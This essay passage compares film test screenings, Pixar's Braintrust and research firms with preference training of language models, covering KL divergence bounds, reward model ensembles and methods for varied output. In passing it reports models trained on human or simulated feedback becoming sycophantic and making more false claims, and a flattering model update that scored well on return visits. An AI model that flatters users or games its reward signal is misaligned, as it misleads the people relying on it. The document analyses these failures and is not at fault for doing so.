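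where C is the collision probability, the chance that two answers to one prompt match, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models. If D is 0.01, the chance of a match can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If D is 0.25, it can rise by up to 50 points. Once D reaches 1, the formula guarantees nothing, because no probability can change by more than 100 points. Choosing the best of only six answers already produces a divergence of about 1. A limit loose enough for useful training is therefore usually too loose to guarantee variety.

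A human release decision is a closer counterpart to final cut, because people can look at the finished model and reject it. But people with that authority can still judge badly. De Luca and Abdy could have delayed the *Joker* sequel, and they liked what they saw. OpenAI's managers could have held back the sycophantic update, but they trusted the A/B test over their own testers. Both releases went ahead even though someone inside the company had doubts.

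### Walter Murch and referred pain

Someone who takes a score seriously still has to work out what caused it. Walter Murch, the editor of *Ghost* and *The English Patient*, compares test audiences to patients with referred pain. A pinched nerve in the shoulder can make the elbow hurt, and a bad doctor operates on the elbow. *Editors vs. Viewers* quotes a passage from his book *In the Blink of an Eye* in which he imagines 80 percent of an audience choosing the same scene as their least favorite. The filmmakers will want to cut that scene, even though it may be fine and the viewers may have missed something earlier that they needed to know.

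Murch gave Hullfish, who interviews film editors, an example from *Ghost* (1990). The villain, played by Tony Goldwyn, is responsible for his friend Sam's death. In one scene the villain spills coffee on his shirt on purpose, takes it off and tries to seduce Sam's grieving partner. Studio executives who had seen only the raw footage worried that audiences would think he was naked, and they wanted to recast the part. Murch took the scene out to calm them.

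Murch then watched the first full assembly with the director, Jerry Zucker, and the writer, Bruce Rubin. The ending bothered all three. Demons drag the villain to hell, which seemed too harsh for a weak man whose theft had gone wrong. Murch suggested putting the seduction scene back. Once it was restored, the same ending made sense, because they had seen the villain betray his friend.

Murch and his colleagues changed only the suspected cause of the problem, whereas most people who found the ending too harsh would probably have asked for a gentler one. The problem disappeared, which is good evidence that they had found the cause, but the audience was three filmmakers who knew what had changed.

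Comedy editors reason in the same way. When a joke fails, Roger Nygard, an editor of *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, first removes pauses and distractions between the setup and the punchline. He then checks whether viewers are still working out the plot.

Directors can also use Murch's comparison as an excuse. If they dislike a note, they can always say the real problem is somewhere else, and then change whatever they like or nothing at all. A studio can check such a diagnosis by revising the suspected cause, showing the film to new viewers and seeing whether they still complain. With about three screenings per film, it can check only a few.

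#### Written critiques and principles

A developer learns even less from a rater's vote than a studio learns from a preview card. Suppose a rater chooses an answer that is accurate, long and flattering over one that is none of these. The vote doesn't show which quality decided it. Other comparisons are needed to separate the three qualities, and if the qualities usually occur together, the reward model may reward all of them. In a written critique, the rater could name the one that mattered.

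But comments alone are not enough. In *Moloch's Bargain*, models that also learned from a simulated audience's written thoughts still made more false claims in most cases. The comments described what the audience liked, but nobody asked, as Murch did, what lay behind a comment or whether acting on it would help produce a persuasive text that stayed faithful to its source.

A written principle can state that aim directly, as the request for truthful answers did in Sharma and colleagues' reward model experiment. But a badly chosen principle can also cause the problem, as some of the rubrics that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested did. An editor can revise a diagnosis after every screening, while a training run may apply a mistaken principle to thousands of answers before anyone notices.

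### Pixar's Braintrust

Experienced filmmakers are more likely than a test audience to find the cause of a problem. At Pixar, a group of them called the Braintrust reviews each film every few months during production. Ed Catmull, then the company's president, describes the group in an excerpt from his book, Catmull and Wallace (2014), *Inside the Pixar Braintrust*. Its members are directors, writers and heads of story, and most have been through the process themselves. They are supposed to identify problems bluntly, but they can't order the director to do anything. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside the Braintrust* (2014), Catmull says this lack of authority is a key to the group's success.

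Catmull uses almost the same medical comparison as Murch. A patient's knee may hurt because of fallen arches, and operating on the knee could make things worse. He prefers to leave the remedy to the director and their team because he thinks they will usually find a better one than the group would.

In one draft of *Toy Story 3* (2010), Woody gives a heroic speech that turns the other toys against Lotso, the bear who rules their day-care center. Andrew Stanton didn't believe it, since the toys already knew that Lotso was bad and obeyed him because he was powerful. During the discussion, the writer, Michael Arndt, began to think of Lotso as Stalin and of his enforcer, Big Baby, as the army. To give the army a reason to change sides, Arndt revealed that Lotso's lies had led Big Baby's owner to abandon him.

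The group sometimes prescribes a remedy. For a long time during development, *WALL-E* (2008) ended with the robot WALL-E rescuing EVE, the robot he loves. Brad Bird told Stanton, the director, that the audience was waiting for EVE to rescue WALL-E, and Stanton wrote that ending. Bird justified the change by what the audience wanted, but few people would call the result pandering, because EVE's change of heart also completed the story Stanton was telling.

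The 13 Pixar films from *A Bug's Life* (1998) to *Monsters University* (2013) each grossed at least $362 million. But besides the Braintrust, Pixar had unusually gifted directors, who mostly made films they had thought of themselves, and it reworked each film many times. We have no similar films made by similar people without a Braintrust, so we can't tell how much its meetings contributed. Catmull calls the system "not foolproof", and in *The Expanded Edition* of his book he rejects the idea that Pixar had found a sure way to make hits.

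*Pixar Cut Elio's Gay Elements* (Miller, 2026) reports that *Elio* (2025) became Pixar's biggest flop in cinemas. Viewers at a 2023 test screening said they enjoyed the film, but none said they would pay to see it in a cinema, according to GamesRadar's *Pixar's Elio reportedly underwent massive behind-the-scenes changes after a test screening*. Pixar's leaders also criticized a later showing, and the director, Adrian Molina, left. The studio then removed signs that the hero might be gay, including a pink bicycle and daydreams about a life with a male partner, according to Out.

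Nobody knows how Molina's version would have done. But "I liked it and wouldn't pay for it" is the kind of note that Murch warns about. Those viewers may have expected to watch the film at home a few months later, in which case changing the hero would not have persuaded them to buy a ticket.

The reports don't say whether the criticism of *Elio* came from the Braintrust. Pete Docter, one of its five original members, now runs Pixar's creative side, so a director may find it hard to treat his notes as optional. A group without formal authority can still put a lot of pressure on someone if its members have power outside the meeting.

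#### Expert raters

Like the members of Pixar's Braintrust, expert raters can see problems other people miss. Expert programmers would probably have caught more of the faulty programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The benefit is less certain for fiction, because experts may disagree, as the screenplay readers in the study by Eliashberg and colleagues did about whether a hero grows. A Pixar director hears each opinion and chooses among them, but preference training combines the experts' votes into one score, so an objection that only one expert understood may be outvoted.

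A developer could test what expertise adds by training one copy of a model on professional writers' choices and another on ordinary readers' choices. Both groups would then compare stories from the two copies without knowing which copy produced which story. If only the writers preferred the copy trained on writers' choices, their expertise would have added a different taste rather than better judgment.

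Braintrust members also have the advantage of distance, because they are judging someone else's film. In the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared, paid workers favored agreement with mistaken moral claims much less than Chatbot Arena's visitors did, and similar distance may explain the difference.

OpenAI's pre-release testers are closer to Pixar's Braintrust than ordinary raters are, because they discuss a whole model and have no power to change it. Advisers without that power depend on a decision-maker who wants to hear bad news. The testers' warnings in April 2025 were less blunt than the Braintrust's notes, and managers set them aside.

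### Watching the audience and hiring a second firm

Long before anyone counted preview cards professionally, Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia Pictures, judged films by his own physical discomfort. According to the Los Angeles Times, he once said a film was exactly 19 minutes too long because his backside had started to itch 19 minutes before the end. Murch thinks there was some truth in this test. Bored audiences fidget, but people absorbed in a film forget that they have been sitting still for two hours.

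Murch told Hullfish that an infrared camera pointed at the audience would be a great learning tool. Hullfish replied that some editors already use one. On *Zombieland: Double Tap* (2019), the editor played the audience footage in a corner of the screen, in sync with the film. Most editors who do this cut comedies or horror films. Murch recorded the audience at the last preview of *Ghost* and played the recording back while mixing, to make sure people could hear the next line over the laughter.

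This kind of evidence shows which moment worked without relying on viewers' memories. It is less useful for a quiet drama, where silence may mean that people are moved or bored. The preview audience for *Little Shop of Horrors* went silent when the leads died, and only the cards showed how few viewers would recommend the film.

Studios can also compare research firms. By 2003, National Research Group (NRG) had several rivals, including the online firm OTX. OTX's founder, Shelley Zalis, said she had told studios early on not to rely on a single company, even hers. Dan Rosen, the head of research at Warner Bros., had become unhappy with interviews in shopping malls because he wanted to reach busy people, not those with half an hour to spare. Joseph Farrell, who had co-founded NRG, answered that a lonely 50-year-old could easily pose as an 18-year-old online. He also warned that using a mixture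 of firms and methods would break up the common standards he had built and make it harder to compare a new film's score with earlier ones.

When executives suspected NRG of overselling, they mentally marked its findings down. That helps someone decide how much to spend on a film, but taking the same amount off every score doesn't change the ranking. A second firm can correct the ranking if it makes different mistakes.

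We can calculate how different they need to be for the earlier example, in which a studio buys the best-graded of 100 scripts and merit and error have equal variance. The table shows the average merit of the winning script when the studio averages several readers' grades. In the last column, half the variance of each reader's error comes from a source all the readers share, such as the same training.

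| Number of readers | Merit of the winner, independent errors | Merit of the winner, half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 2.05 |

Two readers with independent errors are together as accurate as an unlimited number of readers who share half of their errors. A studio would learn more from one firm with a different method than from several that recruit the same people and ask the same questions.

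Different firms can still have the same reason to please their clients. In the podcast by Goetz and colleagues, Ari Virgil-Paige says that the most important question in a focus group is the one that matters most to the client. She tells Goetz that she defers to the truth when the director and the studio disagree. That is a good principle, but the studio is still paying for the research.

#### Several reward models and measures of outcomes

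Developers can use several judges in the same way, and how they combine the scores matters. In the earlier example, one script in a thousand got a huge bonus by mistake, and the winner among 10,000 scripts was no better than average. Suppose three judges make such mistakes independently, and the studio takes the middle score. A script then benefits only if at least two judges mistakenly give it the bonus, which happens about three times in a million. The chance that any of the 10,000 scripts benefits falls from almost 100 percent to about 3 percent. Taking the average wouldn't help, because one huge bonus would still raise a script's score enough to win.

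The small judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* was trained on medians of this kind, but a model trained against it can still exploit any mistakes it makes in imitating them. The leading models may also share errors, as readers with the same training do. Chatbots from different companies write similar answers, so they may also judge answers similarly.

Measuring outcomes in model training is the counterpart of watching an audience in film. It works best when the measured behavior is close to the aim, as laughter is in a comedy. Return visits are a poor measure, since the flattering version of GPT-4o did well on them. The simulated outcomes in *RLHS* better reflect whether the advice was good, unless the simulation is wrong.

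### Testing with the audience a film is meant for

A film for a narrow audience needs a test audience with the same tastes. Online research made it easier to find such people. Goetz, who was OTX's president in 2003, boasted to the Los Angeles Times that the company could reach African American women who had seen a film the previous weekend.

The more a film costs, the larger the audience it needs. De Luca said that the *Joker* sequel may have been "too revisionist for a global mainstream audience". A test audience that enjoyed unconventional sequels might have given it an excellent score, which would have been accurate for those viewers. But there would not have been enough of them to cover the film's cost of about $200 million. A studio that tests a film with the right audience learns how much those viewers like it, but still has to estimate how many of them there are.

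#### Rewards for particular groups and users

Developers can train for each group's preferences separately, as Brodkey and colleagues did with tastes in coffee. They can also collect comparisons between answers similar to those the reference model gives. Oko and colleagues found that the loss from mixed tastes depends on B, a limit on the logarithm of how much more common an answer can be among the compared answers than in the reference model's output. B is about 3 if some answers are 20 times as common, but about 0.7 if none is more than twice as common, which gives a much better guarantee. Comparing answers the reference model rarely gives is like testing a cut of a film very different from the one the studio plans to release.

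Skobelev and colleagues cite several warnings against simulating a group with language models instead of recruiting its members. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can misrepresent identity groups and make their members seem too alike. In 2026 Xie and colleagues compared 15 models on seven surveys and found less variety in the models' answers than in people's.

Skobelev and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on real survey answers brings the variety in its answers closer to that in people's. But their measure doesn't show who holds which opinion. If 60 percent of a group prefers one ending of a film and 40 percent the other, two random members agree 52 percent of the time. Members of a simulated group with the shares reversed also agree 52 percent of the time, but relying on that group's preference would lead to choosing the wrong ending.

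Personalization can also increase flattery, as matching user profiles did in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Developers could reasonably personalize tone, length and entertainment while using the same standard of accuracy for everyone. A shared standard is harder to apply to questions about politics or relationships, where people disagree about what it should be.

### Cheap films and restored versions

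The safeguards described so far protect one film at a time. A studio could apply all of them and still release twenty similar films if the same kind of story tests best every time. To keep its slate varied, it has to make some films that don't need to please most people, and it can afford more of these if they are cheap.

Bong's career shows the difference in scale. *Parasite* (2019) also tested badly, by his account, but won the Oscar for best picture. It cost about $10 million, according to World of Reel, so a studio could have made eleven films at that price for the production budget of *Mickey 17*. If ten had failed and one had become another *Parasite*, the studio might well have come out ahead. Ruimy (2026) reports that Bong now wants to make only smaller films. Nobody has measured how many cheap films a studio needs to keep its output varied. A low budget doesn't guarantee originality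 either, since a company can make cheap copies of the latest hit.

A restored version gives a film a second chance after the studio has changed it, and lets audiences compare the versions without the pressure of an opening weekend. According to Web of Stories' *What do frames feel like?*, Murch re-edited Orson Welles's *Touch of Evil* in 1998 and worked on *Apocalypse Now Redux* in 2001. But a restoration comes too late to help the original release, and it is possible only if someone has kept the footage. The version of *Blade Runner* that Warner Bros. had previewed survived, but RKO destroyed what it cut from *The Magnificent Ambersons*.

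Studios also have a commercial reason to resell an old film as the director's own version. Under the DGA agreement, they may use the label "Director's Cut" only if the director has approved that description. The director's approval doesn't establish which version is better.

Saved copies of a language model are the closest equivalent to preserved footage. Anyone who wants the more varied stories that Olmo 3's base model writes can still get them, but most users will probably never look for them.

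#### Training and prompting for variety

Sameness is a worse problem for language models than for a studio's slate of films because one model writes for millions of people. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI help can improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. Each writer has a reason to accept the help, even if readers end up with less variety.

One remedy is to change the training data. Skobelev and colleagues explain why more human examples should help by splitting the gap between a model's collision probability (the chance that two answers match) and people's into three parts. Two of them, random error from a small sample and the square of any consistent error, can only make the model more repetitive. For instance, if people choose two answers equally often, the chance of a match is 50 percent. A model that learns a 60–40 split from a small sample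 has a 52 percent chance of a match, whichever answer it favors. The third part depends on whether the model's consistent error favors answers that are already common, and it can make the model more or less repetitive. All three shrink as the model gets closer to the human distribution.

Developers can also change which answers they reward. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe Diverse Preference Optimization, which chooses preference pairs by rarity as well as quality. This partly offsets raters' bias toward typical answers. Another method trains a model to avoid specific overused words and phrases, and suppresses about 90 percent of them with a loss of quality below 1 percent. Both methods, like further fine-tuning, require access to the model's parameters.

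Most users can change only the prompt. The experiments on verbalized sampling showed that asking for several answers with their probabilities makes writing more varied, but the model starts afresh with each request, so it may offer a good range of names for a hero and then repeat that range the next time. Banning overused names doesn't solve this. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried lists of banned names, the models overused other names and turned more to invented ones, and the share of names found in real civil registers fell by more than half.

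The researchers therefore gave the system a memory. The model first writes a story with blanks in place of the characters' names, then suggests several sets of names and a probability for each. A separate program records how often the model has used each name, and picks set i with a probability proportional to

p(i) × exp(−λ × s(i))

Here p(i) is the model's stated probability for a set, s(i) is the sum of the overuse scores for the names in the set, and λ controls how strongly the program avoids repetition. Suppose the model gives one set a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and their overuse scores are 0.10 and 0.01. With λ at 10, the program picks the first set 38 percent of the time.

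The chance that two characters in different stories shared a name fell from 7.3 percent to 0.4 percent, the rate expected if the model chose at random from 250 names. Writing the story first and asking for several sets of names cut repetition by 89 percent, and adding the memory brought the reduction to 95 percent. The names remained about as realistic as before. But names are easy to count and replace, and renaming a lighthouse keeper leaves his story much the same. Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave variety in plot and style as an open problem.

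In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models' ideas more original. They gave six open models creative prompts such as "Surprise me" and ordinary ones such as "Be precise", and looked for parameters that mattered much more for the creative prompts. They then strengthened those parameters without further training. On a test that asks for words as unrelated as possible, the models' scores rose by up to 14 percentile points relative to human scores. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many settings and reported the best one for each model.

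The next tests are more convincing because they used new tasks and 720 human raters. The raters found the altered models' suggested uses for everyday objects more original and surprising, by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. Each version of a model gave only 20 answers per task, so the result depends on a small sample.

The suggestions also became less useful. The highest-rated one proposed turning a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters scored it high on originality and surprise but below average on usefulness. Someone brainstorming may welcome the marimba along with nineteen more sensible ideas, but a person who asked for only one suggestion would probably prefer a practical one, such as using the book as a doorstop.
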